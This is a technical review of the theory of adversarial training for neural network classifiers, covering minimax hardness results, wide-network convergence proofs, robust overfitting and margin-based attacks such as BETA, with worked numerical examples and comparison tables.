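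Later work relaxed some of the conditions. *Two-Timescale Gradient Descent Ascent Algorithms for Nonconvex Minimax Optimization* (Lin, Jin and Jordan, 2024) allows losses with kinks, which raises the number of exact gradient evaluations needed in the strongly concave case from $a^{-2}$ to about $a^{-6}$. *Efficient Single-Loop Stochastic Algorithms for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Optimization* (2025) reaches accuracy $a$ in about $a^{-4}$ iterations, but for a weaker notion of stationarity based on the gradients of both players. The 2019 paper shows that accuracy $a$ for the robust loss requires accuracy $a^2$ in this weaker sense, which would take about $a^{-8}$ iterations.

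All these rates require the attacker's problem to be concave, but adversarial training of ordinary neural networks is a nonconvex-nonconcave problem. The 2019 paper calls adversarial training of neural networks a typical nonconvex-concave problem, though it cites the same work by Mądry and colleagues under both categories.

### Why local min-max points are hard to find

Without concavity, training may fail to reach even a local min-max point. Daskalakis and colleagues define one as a pair from which neither player can gain $a$ or more by moving a distance of at most $r$. If gradients change at a rate of at most $\ell$, such a pair always exists when $r<\sqrt{2a/\ell}$. For $(x-y)^2$, $\ell=4$, so with $a=0.01$ the bound allows moves of up to about 0.07. The pair $x=y=0.2$ meets the definition because a move of that size gains either player at most 0.005, which is less than $a$.

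Finding a local minimum of a smooth function is much easier than solving a min-max problem. Every step of gradient descent lowers the function's value, so the function's range limits the number of steps. In a min-max problem, one player's steps lower the payoff and the other's raise it, so the players can return to where they started even if every step improves the payoff for the player who takes it.

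Much of the difficulty in the 2020 hardness proof by Daskalakis and colleagues comes from the linked constraints. Their lower bound on the number of queries holds even for payoffs that are concave in the attack, a case that gradient descent ascent solves efficiently when the constraints are independent. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) proves PPAD-hardness even for bilinear payoffs, the kind in matching pennies, if the players have different linked constraints, although such games are easy to solve when the constraints are independent.

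Bernasconi and Castiglioni needed a different construction to extend PPAD-hardness to independent constraints. Hardness proofs for general games often make one player imitate the other, but in a zero-sum game the imitated player would try to move away. Their construction instead encodes a logic circuit in the distances between pairs of variables, with each player controlling one variable in each pair. Every solution of the game either solves the circuit or makes a pair coincide where it shouldn't, in which case it solves another PPAD-hard problem encoded in the payoff.

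That proof rules out efficient algorithms only if PPAD-hard problems have no efficient algorithms. In *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries*, Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026) removed this condition for algorithms that can only query the payoff's value and gradient at chosen points. Any such algorithm needs exponentially many queries in the number of variables, even if the required accuracy is only polynomially small. By contrast, an ordinary smooth function takes about $1/a^2$ queries for accuracy $a$.

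The problem remains hard even when the payoffs are simple. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026) proved PPAD-hardness in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* for quadratic payoffs in which each variable appears in at most three terms. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (2026) also covers quadratic payoffs, and leaves open whether a coarse approximate equilibrium of a team game is easier to find.

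*CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues, October 2026) showed that min-max optimization is hard even if each player chooses a single number. The result concerns approximate fixed points of gradient descent ascent, where a step barely changes either player's number. Finding one is at least as hard as any problem in CLS, a class that includes finding stationary points of ordinary functions to many digits. A deterministic algorithm needs at least on the order of $1/\sqrt a$ queries to reach accuracy $a$. For an accuracy of one in a million, that is on the order of a thousand queries, so this bound matters only when the required accuracy is very high.

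As worst-case results, these theorems rule out a general guarantee for gradient methods, but not guarantees for payoffs with special structure.

### Which assumptions real networks meet

The table compares the assumptions behind the convergence theorems with an ordinary ReLU classifier trained on cross-entropy.

| Assumption | Theorems that need it | Does the classifier meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Convex, bounded threat set | Wang and colleagues; Lin and colleagues | Yes, for the usual norm limits |
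| Bounded variance of batch gradients | All those that use random batches | Yes, if the gradients stay bounded |
| Smooth loss | Wang and colleagues; Sinha and colleagues; Lin and colleagues (2019) | No, but smooth activations help |
| Concave attacker's problem | Lin and colleagues | No |
| Strongly concave attacker's problem | Wang and colleagues; Sinha and colleagues, through the penalty | No, unless the activations are smooth and the penalty is heavy |

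Recent work still needs strong assumptions. *A sequential smoothing majorant stochastic approximation method for nonconvex nonconcave minimax problems* (2026) describes the attacker's global maximisation as a computational bottleneck. Its version of adversarial training also adds the same change to every input, unlike the standard objective.

*Controlled-Minimax* (Luo, Chen and Zhu, 2026) adds damping to the players' movements and proves that movement near an equilibrium dies out exponentially if the damping is strong enough. But under its equations the players can come to rest anywhere, even where the gradients aren't zero, so the result doesn't prove that they reach the equilibrium. The experiments cover image generators and small test problems, not robust classifiers.

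*Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2025) proves convergence to a global Nash equilibrium, with high probability over the random starting weights. In its game, each player trains a wide two-layer network with smooth activations, and the payoff is strongly convex in one network's outputs and strongly concave in the other's. This excludes an attacker who alters images directly. A separate theorem in the paper covers attacks on inputs, but only for untrained networks that keep their random starting weights. The required width also grows with the cube of the number of training examples, divided by the input dimension. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images with 3,072 colour values each, that ratio is about 40 billion.

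## What is proved about adversarial training of wide neural networks?

Convergence proofs that don't assume the attacker's problem is concave need some other structure, which very wide networks provide. Their weights hardly move from their random starting values during training, which makes the defender's problem nearly convex but leaves the attacker's problem as hard as before.

### The neural tangent kernel

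Take a network with one hidden layer of $m$ units:

$$f(W,x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{r=1}^{m} b_r\,\sigma(w_r^\top x).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the activation function, each $b_r$ is fixed at $+1$ or $-1$, and training adjusts only the vectors $w_r$, which start at random. If $x$ has length 1, changing the output by 1 takes a change of only about $1/\sqrt m$ in each $w_r$, because $m$ small effects add up. With a million units, each one moves by about 0.001. The network therefore stays close to its linear approximation around the starting weights $W_0$:

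$$f(W,x)\approx f(W_0,x)+\nabla_W f(W_0,x)^\top(W-W_0).$$

The right-hand side is linear in $W$, so any loss that is convex in the output is also convex in the weights for every fixed input. The neural tangent kernel, which Jacot and colleagues introduced in 2018 to analyse ordinary training, is

$$K(x,x')=\nabla_W f(W_0,x)^\top\,\nabla_W f(W_0,x').$$

The neural tangent kernel measures how much a training step on $x'$ changes the network's output at $x$. In the limit of infinite width, the kernel stays constant throughout training, and the network learns like a linear model with fixed features.

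In adversarial training, this approximation has to hold at every input the attacker might choose, not just at the training examples as in ordinary training.

### Training against any fixed attack

Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, treated the attack as an arbitrary rule $A$ that takes the current weights and an input and returns an allowed altered input. The rule can be PGD, a single gradient step or no change at all, and its output may jump when the weights change slightly. For $n$ training examples, they distinguish two losses:

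$$L_A(W)=\frac1n\sum_i \ell\big(f(W,A(W,x_i)),y_i\big),\qquad L_*(W)=\frac1n\sum_i\max_{x'\in\mathcal B(x_i)}\ell\big(f(W,x'),y_i\big).$$

$L_A$ is the loss under the training attack. $L_*$ is the robust loss on the training set, which uses the maximum loss over $\mathcal B(x_i)$, the set of all allowed versions of $x_i$. No allowed attack can exceed this maximum, so $L_A\le L_*$.

Let $W_*$ be the weights with the lowest robust loss within a distance $R$ of the start. For the network above with a smooth activation, Gao and colleagues proved that if the width is at least of order $R^4/a^2$, gradient descent reaches weights with

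$$L_A(W_t)\ \le\ L_*(W_*)+a$$

at some step $t$, with high probability over the starting weights. The number of steps is of order $R^2/a^2$ at the smallest such width. The proof borrows from online learning, where a learner faces a new loss function in every round and an adversary may choose it.

1. Freeze the altered inputs that the attack produces at step $t$. On these inputs, the loss is a nearly convex function of the weights.
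2. The weights $W_*$ have a loss of at most $L_*(W_*)$ on the frozen inputs, because $L_*$ covers every allowed change.
3. If the current loss is higher than that, a short gradient step moves the weights closer to $W_*$.
4. The distance to $W_*$ can't fall below zero, so the current loss can't stay too high for long.

With learning rate $\eta$ and gradients of length at most $G$, step 3 amounts to

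$$\|W_{t+1}-W_*\|^2\le\|W_t-W_*\|^2-2\eta\big(L_A(W_t)-L_*(W_*)\big)+\eta^2G^2,$$

plus a small error from the linear approximation. Suppose that $R=3$, $G=1$ and $\eta=a=0.1$, and ignore that error. As long as the loss is more than 0.1 above the target, each step lowers the squared distance by at least $0.02-0.01=0.01$. The squared distance starts at 9 or less, so this can last for at most 900 steps.

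Ties between attacks invalidate the supposed corollary of Danskin's theorem, but they don't invalidate this argument, which doesn't require any step to lower the robust loss.

Gao and colleagues proved a similar theorem for deep ReLU networks with $H$ layers, but their algorithm must pull the weights back whenever they leave the region around their initial values. The required width is of order $R^9H^{16}/a^7$ or $d^2$, whichever is larger, where $d$ is the input dimension. For ten layers, the factor $H^{16}$ alone is $10^{16}$. Gao and colleagues list as a limitation that the bound gets worse with depth.

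### Low loss under the attack is not robustness

The inequality bounds the loss under the training attack from above in terms of the robust loss, but it does not bound the trained network's robust loss, which is the larger quantity. For example, if $A$ returns every input unchanged, the theorem describes ordinary training, which produces networks that are easy to fool.

A linear model with two inputs shows how large the difference can be. The training set consists of $(1,\,0.2)$ with label $+1$ and $(-1,\,-0.2)$ with label $-1$. The attacker may change each value by up to 0.3, and the loss is the distance between output and label. The weights $(0,5)$ give outputs of $1$ and $-1$. An attack that changes only the first value has no effect on them, so $L_A=0$. But lowering the second value of the first example by 0.3 changes its output from $1$ to $-0.5$, so $L_*=1.5$. The lowest possible robust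 loss is 0.3, at the weights $(1,0)$. The weights $(0,5)$ therefore easily satisfy the theorem's inequality even though their robust loss is five times the optimum.

The two losses coincide if the attack always finds the maximum. If it always comes within $\tau$ of the maximum, the robust loss of the trained network is at most $L_*(W_*)+a+\tau$, but $\tau$ is usually unknown for a neural network. Gao and colleagues prove robustness on the training set to the attack used in training, although they conclude more broadly in their abstract that adversarial training "finds a robust classifier". They leave open whether this robustness extends to a larger family of attacks.

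### Can a wide network reach a low robust loss?

The bound is useful only if $L_*(W_*)$ is small, which requires a separate argument. Gao and colleagues assume that threat sets of examples with different labels don't overlap and that some function built from the kernel $K$ is nearly correct on every threat set. They prove that a wide enough network can then approximate this function with weights close to their initial values. The distance $R$ depends on the data, the threat set and the accuracy $a$, but not on the width.

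That distance can be enormous. For the activation $\max(0,z)^2$, Gao and colleagues derived an explicit required width that grows roughly like $(1/a)^{d+1}$. For CIFAR-10 images ($d=3072$) and $a=0.1$, this is about $10^{3073}$, apart from factors that depend on the data.

Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues (2020), in *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training*, removed the exponential dependence on the dimension for data whose inputs are far apart. Their network has one hidden layer of ordinary ReLUs and needs no projection. Inputs have length 1, any two training inputs are at least $D$ apart, and the attacker moves an input by at most $\epsilon$ in Euclidean distance. The required width is polynomial in $d$ and in

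$$\Big(\frac na\Big)^{1/\gamma},\qquad \gamma=D(D-2\epsilon).$$

The proof constructs a robust function by storing the training examples one by one:

$$f^*(x)=\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,q(x_i^\top x),$$

where $q$ is a polynomial that is close to 1 when $x$ is near $x_i$ and close to 0 when $x$ is near any other training input. For vectors of length 1, the inner product of $x_i$ with its own altered versions is at least $1-\epsilon^2/2$. With altered versions of other examples, it is at most $1-(D-\epsilon)^2/2$. The gap between these two values is exactly $\gamma/2$. A narrower gap requires a polynomial of higher degree, and therefore a wider network.

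Zhang and colleagues suggest $D\approx1.22$, the typical distance between random inputs in high dimensions, and $\epsilon=0.05$, which give $\gamma\approx1.38$. With 50,000 examples and $a=0.1$, the expression above is about 14,000. If the two closest images are 0.3 apart, $\gamma$ falls to 0.06 and the expression rises to about $10^{95}$. The polynomial in the theorem may raise either number to a further power. In a sample of 500 CIFAR-10 images, few had very close neighbours, and Zhang and colleagues note that one can drop such images and count them as errors.

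The proof also requires the linear approximation to hold for all inputs at once. For a single input, it fails with probability only about $e^{-m^{1/3}}$. This is so small that polynomial width is enough even after adding up the failure probabilities over a very fine grid of inputs, with a number of points exponential in $d$.

The final guarantee again applies to the loss under the training attack. The function $f^*$ fits the training set robustly, but its output is near zero for inputs far from every training example, so a robust fit to the training set is weak evidence of performance on new data.

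### Robust fitting needs more capacity

Gao and colleagues also proved a lower bound on how flexible a model must be to fit data robustly. They measure flexibility by the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. A four-layer network with order $n$ parameters can fit any labels on $n$ points with a VC dimension as low as order $n\log n$. But a family that can fit any labels on any $n$ well-separated points, and keep each label constant within a fixed radius of its point, has a VC dimension of at least order $nd$.

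The proof uses a cluster of $d$ points very close together, one along each axis from a common centre. A plane can split such a cluster into any two groups, and each group fits inside a ball on its own side of the plane. A classifier that robustly fits the centres of the two balls therefore gives all $d$ points their intended labels. With $n/2$ clusters placed far apart, $n$ robust examples determine $nd/2$ labels, which is about 77 million for data the size of CIFAR-10.

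The number of parameters must grow accordingly, up to logarithmic factors and factors that depend on depth. This agrees with what Mądry and colleagues observed: under adversarial training, very small networks end up giving the same answer for every input. But the bound is for families that can handle every possible arrangement and labelling of the points. Real images have far more structure, so they may need less capacity.

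### Features in real networks do change

The kernel theory assumes that a network's features stay almost fixed. Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel*, measured the kernel of a ResNet-18 on 500 images after each pass through the CIFAR-10 training data. Under both ordinary and adversarial training, the kernel changed quickly during roughly the first 10 passes, then barely changed from one pass to the next until the 100th, when they lowered the learning rate. The assumption therefore fits the middle of training fairly well, but not the beginning. However, comparing neighbouring passes wouldn't reveal whether small changes added up over those 90 passes.

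Keeping weights close to their starting values may itself make a network vulnerable. *Theoretical Analysis of Robust Overfitting for Wide DNNs* (Fu and Wang, 2023) cites a 2022 proof by Wang and colleagues that small input changes can fool two-layer networks of this kind. This need not contradict the existence theorems, because they allow a distance $R$ from the starting weights that may be very large. The need for wide networks is another limitation, though Mianjy and Arora later proved a guarantee for networks of any width.

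### Why long training can lose robustness

Rice and colleagues found in 2020 that after a certain point, further adversarial training makes networks less robust on new data, an effect known as robust overfitting. Theorems about training loss can't explain it, because the training loss keeps falling.

Fu and Wang offer an explanation for infinitely wide networks trained with squared loss. They replace the usual attack with gradient ascent that runs for a fixed time and has no hard limit on the size of the change. With $X$ for the training inputs and $y$ for their labels, the output after training for a time $t$ is then

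$$f_t(x)=f_0(x)-K(x,X)K(X,X)^{-1}\big(I-e^{-K(X,X)\,\Xi(t)}\big)\big(f_0(X)-y\big).$$

The diagonal entries of the diagonal matrix $\Xi(t)$ all equal $t$ in ordinary training, but in adversarial training they are effective training times, which are longer for examples under a stronger attack. If all the effective times grow without limit and the attacks are weak enough, the exponential vanishes and the network ends up the same as one trained without attacks.

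If a network trains on a single example and the attack doubles the error $f(x)-y$ before each update, the weights change twice as fast as in ordinary training but follow the same path to zero error. With several examples, the attack speeds up training on some more than others, so the weights follow a different path, which can pass through more robust networks. Early stopping can preserve that robustness.

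This explanation depends heavily on the modified attack. Once the network fits an unaltered example exactly, the gradient of the squared loss is zero, so the modelled attack can't change the example. An attacker with a fixed threat set could still start from a random point in that set and raise the loss from there. For the modelled attack to stay equally harmful, its learning rate would have to grow without limit as the error shrinks.

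Fu and Wang used the formula to build a robust infinitely wide network, choosing the effective times on 2,000 held-out CIFAR-10 images. With five fully connected layers and $\epsilon=4$ on the 0-to-255 scale, this network classified 29.0% of test images correctly under PGD attack, compared with 16.2% for the kernel without adversarial training and 28.7% for an adversarially trained network of finite width. All three used only 12,000 training images. These results suggest that choosing the effective times well can make the infinitely wide network usefully robust.

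*Understanding Overfitting in Adversarial Training via Kernel Regression* (Zhang and Li, 2023) studies regression with a fixed kernel, a fixed and very small attack radius $\epsilon$, and a penalty of $\lambda$ times the squared size of the function. If $\lambda$ is well below $\epsilon^2$, the adversarially trained function is steeper than the one from ordinary regression, and in the paper's examples it also predicts less accurately. In an example with two data points, choosing $\lambda$ of order $\epsilon^2$ reverses both effects.

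The steepness arises because a small attack is harmless where the function is flat, so training with almost no penalty produces a function that passes through every training point with zero slope. If the true function is $f(x)=x$ and the training inputs are 0 and 1, a function that is flat at both points has to climb faster between them. For example, $3x^2-2x^3$ has a slope of 1.5 at the midpoint, so an attack there does 50% more damage than it would to the true function.

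Simulations with artificial data agreed with this theory, but a test on handwritten digits agreed only partly. With 100 training images of 2s and 7s and the smallest penalty, training with random noise gave a lower error than ordinary regression (0.162 compared with 0.215) and a flatter function. The theory predicts the opposite order, and Zhang and Li suspect that numerical problems explain the mismatch.

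### Margins on separable data

For linear classifiers, the attack has an exact formula, so $L_A$ and $L_*$ are the same. If a hyperplane separates the two classes, its margin is the distance from it to the nearest training point. The classifier with the largest margin $M$ is the most robust against Euclidean attacks. Ordinary gradient descent on the logistic loss already converges to this classifier's direction, but very slowly, because the gradients shrink once every point is on the correct side.

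Charles, Wright and colleagues proved in *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (2019) that adversarial training with attacks of length $\epsilon<M$ reaches a margin of at least $\epsilon$ in a number of steps polynomial in $1/(M-\epsilon)$. Without attacks, reaching that margin can take exponentially many steps.

The gradient steps are essential to this result. Charles and colleagues also considered a defender who keeps all past adversarial examples and, in each round, picks any classifier that gets them all right. In the worst case, this defender's margin stays small for a number of rounds exponential in the dimension. Each new attack rules out only classifiers that point in nearly the same direction as the one just attacked, and a high-dimensional space contains exponentially many well-separated directions.

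Li, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, bounded how quickly the direction of the weights converges. After $T$ steps, the error is of order $1/\sqrt T$ with attacks, up to logarithmic factors, and $1/\log T$ without. Ignoring constants and the number of examples, reaching an error of 0.05 takes about 400 steps with attacks and 485 million without. The faster rate requires an attack radius that approaches the margin $M$ as $T$ grows, so the defender has to know $M$ in advance. With a fixed radius, their bound shrinks only like $1/\log T$.

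For attacks limited in another norm, such as $\ell_\infty$, adversarial training also converges to a different classifier from ordinary training, the one with the largest Euclidean margin after the worst allowed attack. If the attack radius exceeds the largest possible margin in the attack's norm, no classifier can fit all the altered data, and adversarial training becomes equivalent to ordinary training with a penalty on large weights.

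### Networks that learn features

Another group of theorems allows the hidden weights to change substantially but assumes that the data have a specific structure. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, attribute adversarial examples partly to small mixtures of many features that build up in the hidden weights during ordinary training. Suppose a hidden unit has weight 1 on one feature and 0.01 on each of 10,000 others. If a natural input contains ten of the other features at strength 1, they add only 0.1 to the unit's input. An attacker who shifts all 10,000 by 0.03 in the right direction adds 3, which outweighs the main feature's contribution.

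Allen-Zhu and Li proved that, in their setting, ordinary training leaves a ReLU network vulnerable, while adversarial training removes the mixtures of features in its weights. Training against a simple gradient attack then protects the network against every input change of the same size. The kernel theorems do not show that protection against the training attack extends to all attacks.

*Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) also compares standard and adversarial training on structured data by tracking how strongly the weights correlate with each feature. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026), which studies training with a robust network as teacher, proves that the outcome of adversarial training depends on whether the network can learn every training example. If it can, it classifies new data robustly through the learned feature. If a few examples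 are unlearnable, their loss stays high and keeps changing the weights until the network memorises their noise, which eventually makes it less robust on new data. These examples, rather than a weakening attack, cause the robust overfitting here. *Homogenization of $\ell_2$-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (2026) derives exact dynamics for stochastic gradient descent in high dimensions.

The table compares the main assumptions and conclusions.

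| Source | Model and data | Training attack | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Very wide network near its starting weights | Any | Low training loss under the same attack |
| Zhang and colleagues | Wide two-layer ReLU network, inputs far apart | Any | The same, with width polynomial in the dimension |
| Fu and Wang | Infinitely wide network, squared loss | Gradient ascent without a hard limit | Long training ends at the ordinary network |
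| Zhang and Li | Kernel regression | Exact, very small radius | Steeper function than ordinary regression if the penalty is too small |
| Charles and colleagues | Linear classifier, separable data | Exact, radius below the margin | Large margin in polynomially many steps |
| Li and colleagues (2019) | Linear classifier, separable data | Exact, radius close to the margin | Fast convergence to the largest margin |
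| Allen-Zhu and Li | ReLU network that learns features, structured data | Simple gradient attack | Robust to every change of the same size |

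## Should the attacker maximise the defender's training loss?

Standard adversarial training gives both players the same surrogate loss, usually cross-entropy. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey et al., ICLR 2024) argues that this loss suits only the defender.

### An upper bound on errors

Cross-entropy is $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. When the model is wrong, some other label is at least as probable, so $p_y$ is at most $\tfrac12$ and the loss is at least $\log 2\approx0.693$. Cross-entropy divided by $\log 2$ is therefore an upper bound on the error count. This bound is useful to a defender because an average loss of 0.1 implies an error rate of at most about 14%.

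An attacker who raises the bound has no such assurance, because a high loss doesn't imply an error. Suppose an image has ten possible labels and the attacker can choose between two changes. One lowers the correct label's probability to 0.2 and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine labels. The other gives the correct label a probability of 0.45 and a single wrong label 0.55.

| Change | Correct label | Strongest rival | Cross-entropy | Margin of the strongest rival | Error? |
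|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread over nine rivals | 0.20 | 0.089 | 1.61 | −0.81 | No |
| Concentrated on one rival | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.20 | Yes |

An attacker that maximises cross-entropy can choose a change that spreads probability across several wrong labels and leaves the model's answer correct. This is because cross-entropy measures how far the correct label's probability has fallen, regardless of whether any rival has overtaken it. The margin is the strongest rival's score minus the correct label's score, so it is positive exactly when the rival wins. Scores here are the network's outputs before it converts them into probabilities. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) points out that the margin equals the cross-entropy plus the logarithm of the strongest rival's probability.

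The same thing can happen in a real threat set, even with a linear classifier and a perfect attack. Robey and colleagues give an example with three labels and scores $(-x_2,\,-x_1,\,x_1)$. The input is $(0,-1)$, its correct label is the first, and the attacker may move it by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.8. Cross-entropy is highest at $(0,-0.2)$, where it is 0.970, but the scores there are $(0.2,\,0,\,0)$, so the classifier is still right. Moving diagonally to $(0.57,-0.43)$ gives a lower loss, 0.920, but the classifier is wrong there because the third label scores 0.57 and the correct label 0.43.

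The objection has limits that the paper doesn't state. With two labels, cross-entropy rises with the margin, so maximising either one selects the same changes. With $K$ labels, a correct answer has a loss of at most $\log K$, so any higher loss guarantees an error. For ten labels, this threshold is about 2.30. A perfect cross-entropy attack also finds an error whenever some allowed change makes a rival more than $K-1$ times as probable as the correct label. With ten labels, it can miss only errors in which the rival is at most nine times as probable.

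### Separate objectives

Robey and colleagues start from the zero-sum game over the error count and give each player a substitute that gradient methods can handle. The defender keeps cross-entropy, and the attacker maximises the margin of the strongest rival:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\,L(\theta,x+\delta^*,y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \delta^*\in\arg\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S}\ \max_{j\ne y}\ M_j(\theta,x+\delta),\qquad M_j=f_j-f_y .$$

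Here $f_j$ is the score of label $j$. If any allowed change causes an error, a change with the largest margin causes one too. If the largest margin is negative, no allowed change causes an error. Like the spam games, this is a Stackelberg game in which the attacker and defender have separate objectives, but the attacker's underlying goal is still to cause errors.

The maximum over rivals has a kink wherever the leading rival changes. The resulting algorithm, BETA (short for "best targeted attack"), avoids this by making one attempt per rival:

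1. For each rival label $j$, start from a random allowed change.
2. Take $T$ projected-gradient steps that raise $M_j$.
3. Keep the change that achieved the largest margin.

The training method, BETA-AT, then takes an ordinary gradient step on the cross-entropy for the image with that change. With ten labels and ten steps, the attack needs 90 gradient computations per image, compared with 10 for PGD. With 1,000 labels, it would need 9,990. A smoothed version of BETA-AT updates the model using the changes for all rivals, giving more weight to those with larger margins, but it still has to attack every rival.

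### Guarantees with an approximate attack

The equivalence between margins and errors holds for exact maxima, which gradient steps on a neural network may not reach. In their replies to reviewers, titled *A message to the AC*, Robey and colleagues accept this and say they aimed to find the right objective, not to prove that an algorithm can solve it.

How much an approximate attack guarantees depends on its shortfall. Suppose it always comes within $\tau$ of the largest margin. If the best margin it finds is below $-\tau$, no allowed change causes an error. If an error is possible, the attack finds a margin of at least $-\tau$, where the cross-entropy is at least $\log(1+e^{-\tau})$. Hence

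$$\text{adversarial risk}\ \le\ \frac{\text{average loss under the attack}}{\log(1+e^{-\tau})}.$$

For an average loss of 0.2, this bound is 29% with an exact attack and 42% with $\tau=0.5$.

But a cross-entropy attack gives a similar bound. If the attack comes within $\tau$ of the largest cross-entropy, the adversarial risk is at most $(L + \tau)/\log 2$, where $L$ is the average loss. With an exact attack and a loss of 0.2, that is again 29%. The paper's claim that the surrogate "voids all guarantees" is therefore too strong. For exact attacks on the same network, the margin attack's bound is at least as tight, because its cross-entropy can't exceed the maximum that the cross-entropy attack reaches. Neither bound is much use for deep networks, since $\tau$ is usually unknown.

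The two games coincide when there are only two labels, so separate losses also can't fix problems that occur in that case. One such problem is that no convex surrogate leads to the lowest adversarial risk for every two-class data distribution, as Frank (2025) recounts in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*. In a one-dimensional version of the counterexample, both classes are equally common and their inputs are spread evenly between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. A classifier gives the score $1/n$ everywhere except at 0, where it gives $-1/n$. As $n$ grows, its robust logistic loss approaches the minimum, $\log 2$. Yet its adversarial risk stays at 100%, compared with 50% for a constant classifier, because the attacker can move every input of class $+1$ to 0, and the classifier is wrong about class $-1$ everywhere else.

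Frank regards such data as atypical. If the data have a probability density, minimising the surrogate leads to the lowest adversarial risk if and only if some optimal attack leaves almost no inputs at points where both labels are equally likely. The two bell curves meet this condition, because after the attack the labels are equally likely only at the boundary. Frank also proves that if the label probabilities after an optimal attack stay at least a fixed distance from 50–50, the excess adversarial risk is at most proportional to the excess surrogate loss.

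Using separate losses has a disadvantage too. Danskin's theorem lets the defender treat a worst-case change as fixed when computing the gradient only if that change maximises the defender's own loss. A margin attacker's change generally doesn't, so the gradient must also account for how the change depends on the weights. Consider a toy game where the attacker's best choice is $\delta=\theta$ and the defender's loss is $2\delta-\theta$. After the attacker responds, the loss is $\theta$, so the defender should lower $\theta$. But with $\delta$ held fixed, the gradient is $-1$, and a descent step raises $\theta$. BETA-AT also holds the attack fixed. This causes no error if the change is at a corner of the threat set and stays there as the weights move.

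Robey and colleagues leave the convergence of BETA to future work, and so does Robey's thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*. Mianjy and Arora do prove a guarantee for gradient attacks, with a reflected version of the defender's loss as the attacker's objective.

### Margin attacks before and after BETA

In 2020 most papers tested defences only with PGD or weaker attacks. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, named the cross-entropy loss as one reason PGD can overestimate robustness, and introduced AutoAttack as a more reliable test. They noted that the largest margin is positive whenever an adversarial example exists. They ran AutoPGD on 43 networks with three losses. Average accuracy under attack was 54.0% with cross-entropy, 49.5% with the margin, and 48.5% with the margin divided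 by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Changing the attacker's loss therefore showed that attacks using cross-entropy had overestimated robustness by about five percentage points.

Part of that difference comes from rounding. When a network is very confident, the gradient of cross-entropy becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero. For one CIFAR-10 network, this happened to almost every entry of the gradient, and PGD was ineffective until Croce and Hein divided the network's scores by a constant. The figures don't show how much of the difference comes from rounding and how much from the attacker's preference for the wrong changes.

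AutoAttack also includes a version of AutoPGD that targets nine rival labels in turn, which on CIFAR-10 is very close to BETA. Robey and colleagues compared the attacks on nine highly robust CIFAR-10 networks, using 30 steps for both BETA and targeted AutoPGD. Accuracy under BETA was between 0.03 and 0.17 percentage points higher than under the full AutoAttack, so BETA missed very few of the errors that AutoAttack found. But targeted AutoPGD matched or beat BETA on all nine networks. BETA is simpler than the full AutoAttack, which combines four attacks and used 100 steps, and ran about five times as fast.

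These results support margin attacks, but they don't show that BETA improves on earlier ones. The replies to reviewers also describe margin attacks as established and training on them as the new contribution. Attack designers have kept changing the loss. Xie, Zheng and colleagues use the difference between the two labels' probabilities rather than between their scores, and report that this gives the strongest single attack on leading robust networks.

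### Does BETA-AT train more robust networks?

Robey and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with $\epsilon=8$ and tested each against five attacks: a single gradient step, PGD with 10 and 40 steps, BETA and AutoPGD. The table gives each network's lowest accuracy across the five attacks, for both the weights that did best on held-out images and the final weights. TRADES and MART are established variants of adversarial training that modify the loss.

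| Training | Unaltered images, best weights | Under attack, best weights | Under attack, final weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.7% | 43.6% | 39.5% |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 81.6% | 43.3% | 41.0% |
| MART, 10 steps | 78.8% | 44.8% | 41.1% |
| BETA-AT, 5 steps | 87.0% | 41.4% | 41.0% |
| BETA-AT, 10 steps | 85.4% | 44.3% | 44.1% |
| BETA-AT, 20 steps | 82.1% | 45.3% | 45.3% |

With ten steps and the best weights, BETA-AT is about as robust as the other methods and more accurate on unaltered images. Its clear advantage is in the final weights, where it beats PGD training by 4.6 points. A defender who can set aside validation images and stop training early gets most of the same robustness from PGD with far less computation. Small differences in the table deserve some caution, because AutoPGD left the accuracy of the final PGD-trained weights at 42.6%, while the normally weaker 40-step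 PGD attack reduced it to 39.5%.

### Robust overfitting

BETA-AT's robustness hardly falls late in training, while PGD-trained networks lose about four points. Robey and colleagues conclude that robust overfitting results from giving the attacker the wrong loss. Their evidence comes from one network design on one dataset, and they stress in their replies to reviewers that the claim is empirical.

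Besides the loss, the experiment also changes the number of attempts per image, from one in PGD to nine in BETA. Comparing BETA-AT with PGD training that uses nine random starts, or with training on a single margin attack, would help separate the two effects. Another test would be to train on two-class data, where the same perturbations maximise both attackers' objectives. If the cross-entropy attacker causes robust overfitting, the overfitting should largely disappear in that setting.

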